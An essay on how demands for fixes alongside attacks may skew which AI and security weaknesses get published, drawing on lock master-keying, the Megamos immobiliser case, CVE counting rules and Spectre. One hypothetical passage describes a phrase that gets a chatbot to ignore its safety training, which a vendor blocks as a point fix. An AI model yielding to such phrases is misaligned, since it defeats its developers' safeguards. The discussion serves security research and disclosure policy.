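# How requiring fixes alongside attacks affects which AI weaknesses get published

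## How a demand for fixes can filter published weaknesses

Security researchers look for ways to make AI systems fail and publish much of what they find. The people who decide on publication, credit or payment often want a fix, or at least some advice on limiting the harm, to accompany an attack. They have good reason, because a published attack helps attackers as well as defenders. But some flaws are far easier to fix than others. If findings without fixes are harder to publish, the public record will over-represent easily fixed flaws and give readers too optimistic a view of AI systems' weaknesses. Whether this has happened, and how badly, is an open question.

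Car hacking illustrates the difference between a coding error and a design flaw. In the early 2010s, researchers showed that an attacker could get into a car through its internet-connected parts and take over the brakes or open the doors. Simha Sethumadhavan and Adrian Tang of Columbia University discussed the case in 2017 on the blog Computer Architecture Today. The way in was a buffer overflow, a common programming error in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. A programmer can fix this with a length check. But the attack also depended on the design of the whole vehicle, in which manufacturers had connected the circuits that control the car to the circuits that connect to the internet. Fixing the overflow leaves that connection in place, so an attacker who finds another way in could still reach the controls.

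### Patchable and structural weaknesses

The overflow is a patchable weakness, a flaw that a bounded change to one component can remove without changing the design. The joined circuits are a structural weakness, a flaw that follows from the design (or, in an AI model, from the training method), so blocking one instance leaves others. A mitigation is any change that prevents an attack or reduces its success or harm. A fix is a mitigation that removes the weakness. A point fix stops only the demonstrated attack and leaves the underlying weakness in place.

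Most published software flaws look patchable. The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security bugs and keeps a public dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026). One entry concerns a cryptography library whose programmers had set a limit of 22 on a certain kind of protocol extension when there were 23, which can be fixed by changing the number.

The two kinds differ in degree, because whether a change counts as bounded depends on who has to make it and when. Separating a car's circuits is an ordinary design task for a future model but nearly impossible for a car already on the road. Caroline Trippel of Stanford University, summarising a 2020 panel on hardware security for Computer Architecture Today, wrote that flaws discovered after chips are manufactured are difficult, if not impossible, to patch. This is true even when the original error was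 small.

The label also depends on whether it is applied to a single bug or a class of bugs, because many patchable bugs can come from one structural weakness. Each buffer overflow on Anthropic's list can be patched, but overflows as a class have persisted since at least 1988, when the Morris worm exploited one. They are still common on the list in 2026, largely because some widely used programming languages let a program write past the end of a buffer.

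Structural weaknesses can still be fixed. Sethumadhavan and Tang credit the car research with improving the security architecture of newer vehicles, where redesign fixed, or at least reduced, flaws that a patch could not. Calling a weakness structural means that the fix requires a change to the design, and usually that the change will be slow, expensive and made by someone other than the person who found the flaw.

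A flaw that can be patched may also remain unpatched. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight.

### Fix requirements, from weakest to strongest

A fix requirement is any rule or habit that makes publication, credit or payment for an attack depend on a mitigation. Different people impose these requirements, which range from a polite suggestion to a refusal to pay.

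The mildest version is a request to discuss mitigations. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences on language processing, has authors complete a checklist that suggests they consider citing earlier work on mitigation and gives "providing defenses in addition to attacks" as one example. Reviewers are not allowed to reject a paper merely because its author did not answer yes. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, goes a little further. Under its current handbook, researchers whose work could open security holes should take "concrete steps to recommend or implement" protection, so a recommendation is enough.

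A somewhat heavier demand is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay. NeurIPS wants authors who expose a flaw in a system to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner, which in practice lets the vendor set the terms. When Anthropic finds a flaw, it names the affected project and the type of bug only once the disclosure window closes. The Decoder gave 90 days as the industry's standard deadline and reported that Anthropic could not yet describe most of its findings without putting users at risk. Such a deadline delays publication but doesn't strictly require a fix, since the finder can publish when time runs out even if the vendor has done nothing.

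Requiring researchers to wait for a patch is stricter, because the delay lasts as long as the vendor takes. A draft Chinese regulation, translated by DigiChina, would have barred anyone from disclosing vulnerability information before the provider or operator released patches or preventive measures. The final rules of 2021 are less strict. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, researchers may not disclose details before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to patch, and they need a ministry's approval for exceptions. The law firm Garrigues adds that platforms that publish vulnerabilities must generally wait until there is a way to fix them. It is hard to say what "a reasonable chance to patch" would mean for a flaw that no patch can remove.

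Reviewers can instead ask the researcher to supply a tested defence, which moves the work from the vendor to the person who found the problem. The clearest written statement of a similar expectation is in NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*. Where a new adversarial attack might give malicious people an unbalanced advantage, "defenses and other mitigation strategies would be expected, as is standard in computer security". The guidelines set no standard for how good the defence had to be, so reviewers could have asked for anything from a paragraph of advice to experiments.

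Reviewers may also demand fixes when no written policy requires them. In *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had reviewed for the top computer-security conferences. The interviewees named 16 criteria for judging a paper and 52 "red flags" that lead to rejection, and they had no shared standard. Without one, a single reviewer's personal view that attacks should come with defences can get a paper rejected.

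A demand for fixes filters most strongly when researchers are paid only for flaws that can be fixed. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a published scope. OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems in March 2026, with a list of categories that qualify. It may consider paying for a flaw outside that list if the researcher identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which is close to requiring that the flaw be patchable. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, are out of scope, though OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for certain kinds.

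Employers can impose any of these requirements on their own staff. A company that sells the affected system can refuse to approve a paper for publication until the product team has a fix, and outsiders will rarely learn that the paper existed.

### How the record could become skewed

Most obviously, a demand for fixes can keep findings unpublished. A researcher may discover a structural weakness, have no fix to offer, and so fail to get the paper accepted or cleared. But papers fail for many other reasons. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, mohannadcse describes serving on the 2026 programme committee of IEEE S&P, one of the top security conferences. The conference accepted two of the 20 papers mohannadcse reviewed. Many of the others reported real and previously unknown vulnerabilities. The reviewer blames the rejections on vague threat models and missing research questions, and does not mention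 a missing fix. An unpublished attack is therefore weak evidence of a fix requirement unless someone knows why it went unpublished.

A paper can also report a structural weakness as if it were a single bug that has been fixed. Suppose a researcher shows that a certain phrase gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The vendor blocks the phrase, the paper reports that the vendor has resolved the issue, and readers consider the problem solved. Every sentence in the paper may be true, but training leaves many such phrases, and the vendor has blocked only one. A fix requirement encourages this kind of write-up because an author who admits that no fix exists for the underlying weakness has nothing to put in the mitigation section.

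Researchers can also avoid a topic before they find anything. A doctoral student who expects trouble publishing an unfixable weakness has reason to work on something else, as does a bounty hunter who sees that a program's scope excludes such weaknesses. This may matter more than the other two routes, and it is the hardest to detect because it leaves no rejected manuscript or suppressed finding.

### An invented example

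The size of the effect depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured, so the numbers below are invented to show how those quantities combine.

Suppose researchers find 100 weaknesses, 60 patchable and 40 structural. A fix is available for 80% of the patchable ones and 10% of the structural ones. So 48 patchable and 4 structural weaknesses have a fix, while 12 patchable and 36 structural ones don't. Venues publish half of the papers that come with a fix. The table shows the outcome under different treatments of papers without one.

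| Treatment of findings without a fix | Patchable findings in print | Structural findings in print | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues never publish them | 24 | 2 | 8% |
| Venues publish a quarter of them | 27 | 11 | 29% |
| Venues publish half of them, as with the others | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Venues never publish them, but half of the 36 unfixed structural findings carry a point fix and pass as fixed | 24 | 11 | 31% |

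Under equal treatment, the published record reflects the true share of structural weaknesses, which is two in five, but under the strict rule a reader would conclude that the share is about one in thirteen.

The one-in-two publication rate does not affect this result, which depends on the ratio *r* between the chance of publishing a paper without a fix and the chance of publishing one with a fix. Structural papers appear in proportion to 4 + 36*r* and patchable ones in proportion to 48 + 12*r*, so the structural share is (4 + 36*r*) / (52 + 48*r*). That share is 8% at *r* = 0, 20% at *r* = ¼, 29% at *r* = ½, and 40% at *r* = 1. A venue that accepts one paper in eight, as IEEE S&P does, produces the same distortion as a less selective one if *r* is the same. The share rises fastest when *r* is near zero, so even a modest willingness to publish findings without fixes removes a good deal of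 the distortion.

In the last row of the table, 9 of the 11 structural findings are falsely described as fixed. Yet the structural share is 31%, almost the same as the 29% under the lenient rule, where every description is correct. Telling the two situations apart would require checking whether the fixes work, not just counting papers by type.

Researchers who expect the strict rule may change what they look for. If they move half of their structural work to patchable targets, they find 80 patchable weaknesses and 20 structural ones. The strict rule then lets through 32 patchable weaknesses and 1 structural one, so 3% of the published weaknesses are structural. Dropping the rule the next day would raise that share only to 20%, because the researchers never found the other structural weaknesses.

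The distortion depends on the gap between the assumed fix rates, 80% for patchable flaws and 10% for structural ones. If the rates were equal, no fix requirement could change the mix of published findings. Anthropic's dashboard suggests that the patchable rate can be much lower than 80%, at least for a while. If only one patchable flaw in eight had a patch, the strict rule would let through about 4 patchable and 2 structural findings. The record would be nearly empty, but 35% of it would be structural, which is close to the right proportion. However, the dashboard figure comes from a year in which AI tools flooded maintainers with reports. Patches for missing length checks tend to arrive eventually, while redesigns often do not, so the gap between the two rates probably grows over time.

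### Signs to look for

Nobody can run this calculation on the real record, because nobody knows the true mix of weaknesses and published papers cannot reveal it. *Attack papers are case studies* (2018), a post on the security blog Bentham's Gaze, compares an attack paper to a medical or psychological case report, which is good evidence that something can happen but poor evidence of how often it does. The remaining option is to check whether the histories of particular weaknesses fit a filter. Four signs would be evidence of one.

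- Insiders knew long before publication. If engineers, tradespeople or company staff had known of a structural flaw for years while the literature was silent, something kept it out. That something might have been a fix requirement, but secrecy for commercial reasons leaves the same trace.

- Records list instances and not the class. A database with forty entries for forty products, and none for the design they share, turns one structural weakness into forty patchable ones. Some databases exist to track individual products, however, and would do this with no pressure on researchers at all.

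- Attached fixes soon fail. A fix that other researchers break within months was probably a point fix. Honest failure is common too. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many defences for machine-learning models, described in 2024 how one that a top conference had accepted fell to an attack, and how the authors' repairs then fell as well. Those authors set out to build a defence and had no attack paper to get past reviewers, so frequent failure shows how little an attached fix proves without showing why somebody attached it.

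- Attack-only papers are rare where the requirement is strong. An attack-only paper is one whose contribution is an attack and which offers no tested mitigation. Hardware security comes close to a natural comparison. Sethumadhavan and Tang found a distaste for attack papers among computer architects, some of whom considered attacks "brutish and not constructive" (they admit that they asked a statistically insignificant sample). Trippel's count of papers from 2015 to 2019 fits: hardware-security work at architecture conferences was mostly defensive, and at security conferences mostly attacks. But architects build things for a living, and authors with an attack to publish may simply send it to the venue that likes attacks.

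None of these is strong evidence alone, but a case with three or four of them would be hard to explain without some kind of filter.

### The claim that attacks are over-rewarded

Many people in the field see the opposite problem, that incentives favour attacks. Zhang (2026) argues this in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counting 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among the works that 16 review articles cite. Zhang's explanation is that an attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slower or less useful. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) similarly argues that a defence has to satisfy a "for all" condition, while an attack has to satisfy only a "there exists" condition. It mentions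 a defence, rejected by reviewers at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, whose authors asked how to design a more effective adaptive attack (one built with knowledge of the defence) and got no reply.

Sethumadhavan has complained of the same habit in a separate post on Computer Architecture Today, describing an imaginary reviewer who sees no point in a defence that has any weakness or that somebody will break within a year. Teaching slides from KAIST, a South Korean university, link a new attack paper with "high citation" and describe defence papers as difficult to write in crowded areas.

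The filter can exist even if all of this is true, because Zhang compares attacks with defences, while the filter affects which attacks get published. Every finding in the invented example is an attack. The claims do conflict over the value of *r*. If reviewers favour attacks as much as Zhang believes, they may not care much whether a paper includes a fix, in which case *r* is near one and the skew is small. Zhang's count cannot settle this, because Zhang sorted papers containing both an attack and a defence by their dominant contribution, so many of the 644 may include a mitigation.

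The harsh treatment of defences could make the filter worse. If reviewers who want a defence alongside an attack hold it to the "for all" standard, someone who finds a structural weakness has almost no chance of meeting the demand, and the finding goes unpublished. If reviewers are more lenient about a two-page defence at the end of an attack paper, point fixes are accepted, and the weakness enters the literature as a solved problem. While discussing objections, Zhang raises a related worry that a push for more defence papers could produce defences that are premature, weak or misleading.

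There is also some evidence that publishing an attack without a fix can lead others to fix the weakness. Sethumadhavan and Tang describe a 2015 attack that spied on a computer's processor through a web browser. In response, several major browsers adopted mitigations using an approach that a 2012 paper had proposed but no one had shipped.

Zhang wants better incentives for defence research but leaves open what they should be. Money and credit for separate defence papers would encourage more defences without affecting attack papers. Requiring every attack paper to include a defence would also increase the number of defences, but it would push *r* towards zero.

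## Master-keyed locks and car immobilisers: flaws without a quick fix

The argument over publishing security flaws is older than computers. At the time of London's Great Exhibition of 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked locks by Chubb and Bramah, two of the most respected English makers. Some people worried that discussing lockpicking publicly would teach thieves how to do it. In the *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), edited by Charles Tomlinson, Hobbs and Dodd called this a fallacy. Rogues knew "much more than we can teach them", they wrote, and had understood lockpicking long before locksmiths discussed it among themselves. They argued that if a lock was weaker than people supposed, honest owners needed to know, because dishonest people would use the knowledge anyway.

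Hobbs sold locks, so he gained when customers lost faith in his rivals. His argument assumes that thieves already know about the flaw and that owners who learn of it can do something about it. Two later cases give reason to doubt both assumptions.

### A master key from an ordinary key

In many offices and dormitories, each door has its own key, and a master key opens them all. In *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002), Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, showed that anyone with one ordinary key and access to its lock can work out the master key. He called this rights amplification, a computer security term for turning limited access into wider access. IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in 2003.

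Most such doors have pin tumbler locks. The key lifts a row of pins, and the lock turns only if every pin reaches the right height. Makers use a few standard heights, so a key can be written as a short string of numbers. To let a master key work as well, a locksmith gives each pin a second height that allows the lock to turn. But the pins don't all have to match the same key. If the ordinary key is 11111 and the master is 44444, the lock also opens for 11114, 41411 and every other mixture, 32 keys in all. The holder of the ordinary key can therefore find the master's height at one position without knowing any of the others.

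A lock with *P* pins and *D* possible heights for each pin has *D*<sup>*P*</sup> possible keys. Someone who can test each position separately needs at most *P* × (*D* − 1) tests, because the numbers of tests for each position are added rather than multiplied.

| Pins | Heights | Possible keys | Most tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1,024 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 4,096 | 18 |
| 6 | 7 | 117,649 | 36 |
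| 7 | 10 | 10,000,000 | 63 |

The comparison slightly overstates the attack's advantage. In one common scheme, the master key never has the same height as an ordinary key at the same position, so the holder of a five-pin key has only 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, candidates for the master. That is still about sixteen times the attack's 15 tests. A sixth pin multiplies the possible keys by four but adds only three tests, so using more pins, the usual way to strengthen a lock, does very little against this attack. Blaze tried the method on ten systems with locks from five manufacturers and found the master key every time, usually within minutes.

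A redesign can remove this structural weakness. Locks with a "master ring" have separate mechanisms for the two keys, so a key that mixes cuts from both doesn't open them. However, they are easier to decode for someone who takes one apart, and they had largely fallen out of favour by 2002. A locksmith can also add false heights that belong to no master key. On a five-pin lock, one false height per pin leaves the attacker with 32 possible master keys instead of one, but it also reduces the number of usable keys and makes the lock easier to pick.

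*Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003), a fact sheet for building managers, warned that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. It suggested keeping keys in a locked cabinet, or giving each floor or department its own master system so that a stolen master key would open fewer doors. It also listed locks with hard-to-obtain key blanks, but cautioned that these often only appeared to offer protection.

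Blaze's paper would have met a request to discuss mitigations, but not a requirement to include a tested defence, because Blaze tested none. A requirement to wait for a fix could have delayed publication indefinitely.

### What locksmiths already knew

Blaze doubted that the discovery was new. He mentions a 1987 message describing a similar method, sent to a private mailing list, and several correspondents recalled such tricks from college. But he found no account of this attack in the published literature of locksmiths or the underground, and people who used master-keyed locks seemed unaware of the risk.

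In January 2003 the New York Times ran a story on the paper, and angry locksmiths wrote in. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) reports that most of the letters complained both that everybody already knew the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. A few added that it couldn't work. Blaze also heard that the industry had known about the method for over half a century, had not warned its customers, and sometimes used it to recover lost master keys for a fee.

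The half-century figure is hearsay, but others in the trade supported the general claim. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith replying on a security mailing list, wrote that the techniques were more than 100 years old and that the trade association's course on master keying covered them. FacilitiesNet's *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, an article for building managers, described the method as "once considered a trade secret among locksmiths". Darlington's own example involves a slightly different method. At a locksmiths' convention in Las Vegas, a group worked out their hotel's master key by comparing four or five keys from different floors. Blaze's paper lists that method among those already known, and it needs several keys where the new attack needs one. Many locksmiths evidently knew that ordinary keys could give away a master key, and some knew the particular method in Blaze's attack,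 though it is less certain how many did and since when.

Blaze thought that the two complaints contradicted each other, but both can be true if every locksmith knows a method and few tenants do. Even together, they don't excuse the trade for not telling customers about the risk, because a customer who has never heard of it has no reason to pay for a master ring.

Another reply, *Master Key Copying Revealed*, made a calmer objection on a cryptography mailing list. The writer had once got into a building with a coat hanger, a credit card and a penknife, and thought locks were usually the smallest part of the problem. The writer also argued that anyone who needed serious security should hire a specialist, who would already know about key decoding. That may be right for a bank, but a university with thousands of student keyholders would probably have liked to know about the flaw.

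None of these critics asked Blaze for a fix. Resistant designs existed throughout the years when the attack went unpublished, and some were on sale. Trade secrecy explains the gap in the literature better than any fix requirement does. Blaze spent some months privately telling lockmakers, police and security specialists about the attack, and went public once there were signs that the details were circulating underground.

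### The Megamos injunction

A car immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless it detects the right chip in the key. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) examined one of the most widely used immobilisers, which Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen, Volvo and others had installed. Local police had told them about unexplained car thefts and suspected that the thieves were using electronic "diagnostic" devices.

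Of the three attacks the paper describes, two exploited patchable weaknesses and one exploited a structural weakness. The first worked because some carmakers chose secret keys with long runs of zeros. The second worked because many chips had unlocked memory or a publicly known default PIN. Better settings prevent both, and an owner with a suitable radio reader could lock the memory at home. The third exploited the cipher, the secret procedure by which key and car recognise each other. The secret key is 96 bits long but the cipher's internal state is only 56 bits, so an attacker has to try about 2<sup>56</sup> possibilities instead of 2<sup>96</sup>. According to the paper, repairing that would take "a complete redesign of the cipher".

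The researchers told the chip's manufacturer, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012, nine months before they planned to publish. The usual wait for hardware was six months, according to Communications of the ACM (2013). But EM had only built the chip. The French company Thales had designed the cipher, and Delphi sold the finished immobilisers. Volkswagen, which put them in its cars, learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. Volkswagen then went to the High Court in London, which it could do because Flavio Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham that February.

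On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, a temporary order pending a full trial, in a claim for misuse of confidential information. York University's case note *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that English law generally lets people take apart a product they have bought to see how it works. But the researchers had extracted the cipher from Tango Programmer, a third-party tool for making car keys. The judge thought it likely that the tool's maker had obtained the cipher improperly and that the researchers should have realised this.

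The judge then weighed the public interest, setting "the high value of academic free speech" against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He also criticised the researchers for refusing to delay publication further. They took responsible disclosure to mean giving the manufacturer a fixed period and then publishing whether or not it had acted, but he considered it irresponsible to publish over the carmaker's objections.

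Volkswagen had offered to accept a redacted paper, but the researchers declined on public-interest grounds, according to ITPro's *The curious case of Volkswagen's fight with the car hacking scientists*. After the ruling, the University of Birmingham agreed to "defer publication", Satter (2013) reported in *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack*. The researchers withdrew the paper from the USENIX Security conference. Verdult and colleagues published a short notice containing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a kind of fingerprint that revealed none of the text but could later prove what they had written. Roel Verdult still spoke at the conference that August, but could not discuss the flaw in the cipher.

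Verdult and colleagues published the full paper two years later and presented it on 12 August 2015. Infosecurity Magazine's *VW Hushed Up Auto Security Flaw for TwoYears* reported that Volkswagen had agreed to publication after months of negotiation, on condition that the researchers leave out certain details. The omission seems to have been small, since the researchers still promise the cipher and its protocol "in full detail" in the published version.

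### Was the missing fix the reason?

Infosecurity Magazine attributed the trouble at least partly to the lack of a fix. This explanation has some merit, because the judge's worry about millions of cars would have carried much less weight if Volkswagen could have updated them in a month.

Most of the evidence suggests that the lack of a fix was not what held up publication. The programme committee at USENIX Security had accepted the paper although it offered no repair for the cipher in existing cars. The claim of confidentiality would have stood even if a fix had been ready. The redacted version that Volkswagen proposed would have left the same cars on the road with the same cipher. When the paper finally appeared, the researchers understood that somebody had dealt with the weak keys and the unlocked memory, but the cipher still needed a redesign, and the change that allowed its publication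 was a deal between the parties.

An earlier case involving the same research group supports this reading. In 2008 the chipmaker NXP sued to stop the group from publishing flaws in the Mifare Classic, a smart card that was also already in circulation, on Dutch public transport and in London's Oyster card. A Dutch judge allowed publication, citing freedom of expression and the care the researchers had taken in telling NXP. Two cases in different countries can't show what caused the different outcomes, but the lack of a fix evidently wasn't enough to prevent publication in the Dutch case.

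So Megamos is mainly a case of trade secrecy and legal risk, though the lack of a fix made the judge more cautious. Its effect on the public record was still much like that of a fix requirement. For two years the researchers could discuss the configuration mistakes but not the cipher. This happened because explaining a bad setting requires little knowledge of the product's insides, whereas explaining a design flaw usually means describing the design, which may be secret. Confidentiality law can therefore hold back structural weaknesses more than patchable ones without anyone asking whether a fix exists.

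Legal risk may also deter people who are never taken to court. Sunoo Park and Daniel R. Thomas interviewed security researchers about their experiences of legal risk for a 2026 study. The blog post *Above the Parapets* presents the study as evidence that overbroad anti-hacking law discourages legitimate work.

### Owners who cannot replace the hardware

The objectors still have a good argument that doesn't depend on trade secrets. A software company can send an update, but a car owner can't install a new cipher and a university can't change thousands of locks overnight. Publication may give thieves a method years before the owners, who never agreed to the risk, can remove the weakness. Cyber Defense Magazine's *VW Spent Two Years Trying to Hide a Security Flaw* quotes Tim Watson, director of cyber security at the University of Warwick, who called the Megamos flaw serious and "not very easy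 to quickly correct".

Hobbs's old argument that rogues already know the weaknesses only partly holds for Megamos. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) names four commercial locksmith tools that already contained the cipher, so the cipher was not well hidden. But none of the four could recover a car's secret key, so the published analysis added something a thief couldn't get by buying one. All three of the paper's attacks involve computing with the cipher, so withholding it would have hindered those that need little computation as well as the one that needs a lot.

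A better reply is that owners can often reduce the risk without replacing anything. A building manager who knows about the master-key attack can quickly take the pharmacy and the server room off the master system. Owners of cars with Megamos immobilisers had fewer options. They could lock the chip's memory, but they could do little about the attack on the cipher except be careful about whom they gave their keys to, because that attack requires access to both the car and the key. On this point, the case for publishing every detail is much stronger for locks than for immobilisers.

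Waiting also does harm, and more of it if nobody uses the time to build something better. For decades, customers bought locks with a weakness that the trade apparently knew about. The car researchers estimated that a better chip would cost at most a dollar more, in models that could sell for $50,000, and were surprised that manufacturers hadn't switched. A notice that named the weak cipher without explaining how it worked would have let buyers know what to avoid while giving thieves less help. But other researchers couldn't have checked the claim, and Volkswagen would have been free to dispute it.

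## Coordinated disclosure and Spectre: rules built around patches meet a design flaw

By the time of the Megamos case, software researchers had worked to fixed disclosure deadlines for more than a decade. The judge nevertheless thought it irresponsible to publish at the end of a fixed period over the carmaker's objections.

### Publishing on a deadline

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of flaws between finders and vendors since 1988, according to its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Researchers who lost patience with a vendor could publish faster by posting the flaw to a public mailing list such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. The vendor, its customers and criminals would then all learn of it at the same time. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days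 after receiving a report, even if no patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000).

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day term for publishing flaws, whether or not a fix exists. The centre doesn't wait for a fix because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible route to publication often go public on their own to force the vendor to act. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the repair needs "hard changes", such as a new version of a standard or of an operating system's core components. Such flaws are often structural, so structural weaknesses tend to wait longer even under a policy that doesn't require a fix.

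Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor ships a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. If not, it publishes at the deadline, unless the vendor commits to shipping a fix within the next 14 days, in which case it publishes by day 120. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timetable for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Since July 2025 the team has also announced within about a week that it has reported a flaw, without giving technical details. Willis (2025) presented this as a way to speed up fixes that must pass between companies before they reach users.

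Deadlines like these work against suppression. By July 2025 Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline and published 95 of them with no patch available. It also publishes details when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw. In the terms of the invented example, *r* is close to one, since a missing fix hardly affects whether the team publishes. Vendors fixed the other 95.5% in time, which suggests that Project Zero mostly finds patchable flaws. If so, that is because of what its researchers look for, since its policy would allow them to publish structural weaknesses too.

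However, Google Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws fits patchable flaws better than design flaws. The team argues that attackers gain little because unfixed cases are few, a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline, and a single bug is rarely enough for a working attack. It concedes that some attackers wait for published bugs that need little further work, such as design flaws. A design flaw may also remain unrepaired for years after publication. Other benefits then have to justify publishing it, such as letting owners protect themselves or prompting engineers to build something better.

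### One number per fix

Once a flaw is public, it usually gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public numbering system for individual software and hardware flaws. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the numbers. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026 and don't require a fix before a flaw is listed. Organisations should assign a number "whether or not a Fix is available".

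Individual organisations can be stricter. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation assigns identifying numbers to flaws in software related to the Erlang programming language. Its checklist for deciding whether an issue warrants a number includes whether a change to the affected product could fix it. A weakness that can only be fixed by changing something else might fail that test.

Under the official rules, fixability mainly affects how many CVE numbers a set of flaws receives. Two flaws get separate numbers if they are "independently fixable". MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* (an older version, on a page dated 2018) explains that two bugs meet this test if a programmer could fix one without fixing the other, even if the vendor chooses to fix both at once. The CVE Program (2016) had proposed the test in a draft, to replace counting by type of vulnerability. When an organisation can't tell whether two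 flaws are independently fixable, it should assign one number.

A flaw that appears in many products can get one number or many, depending on how the products came to share it. The table shows how the current rules would number an imaginary flaw in forty products.

| Why forty products have the flaw | CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| They all contain the same faulty code | 1 |
| Each maker wrote its own code and made the same kind of mistake | 40 |
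| They follow a shared specification that has a safe way to use it, and every maker missed it | 40 |
| They follow a shared specification that nobody can use safely | 1 |
| Nobody knows whether they share code, or whether a safe way exists | 40 |

The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how deep a weakness goes. A specification that nobody can use safely is about as structural as a flaw can be, yet it gets a single entry, just as a typing error in a shared library does. If the specification can be used safely but nearly everyone gets it wrong, the list shows forty apparently separate bugs, each with its own product and perhaps its own patch.

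The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product, and every record must name at least one product. A separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of weakness, and organisations should label each CVE record with its CWE type. This system suits an administrator who needs to know which version to install, but an organisation can work through all its unpatched CVEs without addressing the weakness that produced them.

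The rules also exclude some results of structural weaknesses. A way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. However, flaws found only in online services can now receive numbers, which the older MITRE rules did not allow, and no one may refuse a number solely because a product uses AI.

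A 2013 case shows how a hardware weakness can be recorded as a software bug. Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner showed that one program could learn another's secrets by timing its own access to the cache, a small store of recently used data that programs on the same processor share. CERT/CC recorded a CVE number for GnuPG, an encryption program vulnerable to the attack, and GnuPG's developers fixed the bug in version 1.4.14. CERT/CC listed the processor makers as "Not Affected" because the cache was working as designed, though its notice warned that any shared cache might be open to such attacks.

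### How Spectre works

Yarom was later one of the researchers behind Spectre, which uses the same kind of timing. A processor is much faster than the memory it reads from. When a program reaches a decision that depends on a value that hasn't yet arrived from memory, the processor guesses the outcome and works ahead, which is called speculative execution. This saves time if the guess is right; otherwise, the processor discards the work and takes the correct path.

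In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed that work the processor discards can still change what is in the cache. An attacker can make the processor guess wrong and briefly handle secret data that the program's own checks should have kept out of reach. The attacker then times later reads to find out what the cache holds and infers the secret from that. The researchers used this method to read the entire memory of a test program. They also wrote JavaScript that read data from the browser running it.

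Spectre can work against a program that has no bugs. The weakness comes from the processor guessing ahead, which *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) calls the most important optimisation in essentially every modern high-performance processor. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the attack on chips from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm.

### Seven months of secrecy

Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). Other teams found it later and joined Horn and the companies in keeping it private, according to Communications of the ACM. Project Zero's 90-day deadline was 30 August, but Google extended it twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*.

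The secret got out slightly early. SecurityWeek reported that the fix required changes to operating systems, and that outside experts worked out from developers' preparations that processors had a serious flaw. The Register ran a story on 2 January, and the researchers published the next day. They had waited 216 days, the longest of the ten exceptions that Google Project Zero lists.

The companies also controlled who knew in the meantime. Intel didn't tell US-CERT, the American government's computer security body, until 3 January, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. Intel said this was because no hackers had exploited the flaws. A committee of the House of Representatives later sent the companies questions about who had proposed the embargo and how it had affected critical infrastructure.

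### Published with stopgaps

The researchers announced a related flaw, Meltdown, at the same time. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's protected memory, mainly on Intel chips. A software patch called KAISER could block Meltdown but did not protect against Spectre. Schneier (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, wrote that patching Meltdown could reduce a computer's speed by almost a third, while Spectre had no patch and fixing it would require redesigned processors, which would take years.

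Meltdown and Spectre are useful to compare because many of the same researchers and companies handled both flaws under the same embargo. The researchers published both in detail even though only Meltdown had a fix, so a missing fix was not enough to stop publication. However, withholding Spectre alone might have achieved little, since anyone who had read about Meltdown would have known roughly where to look.

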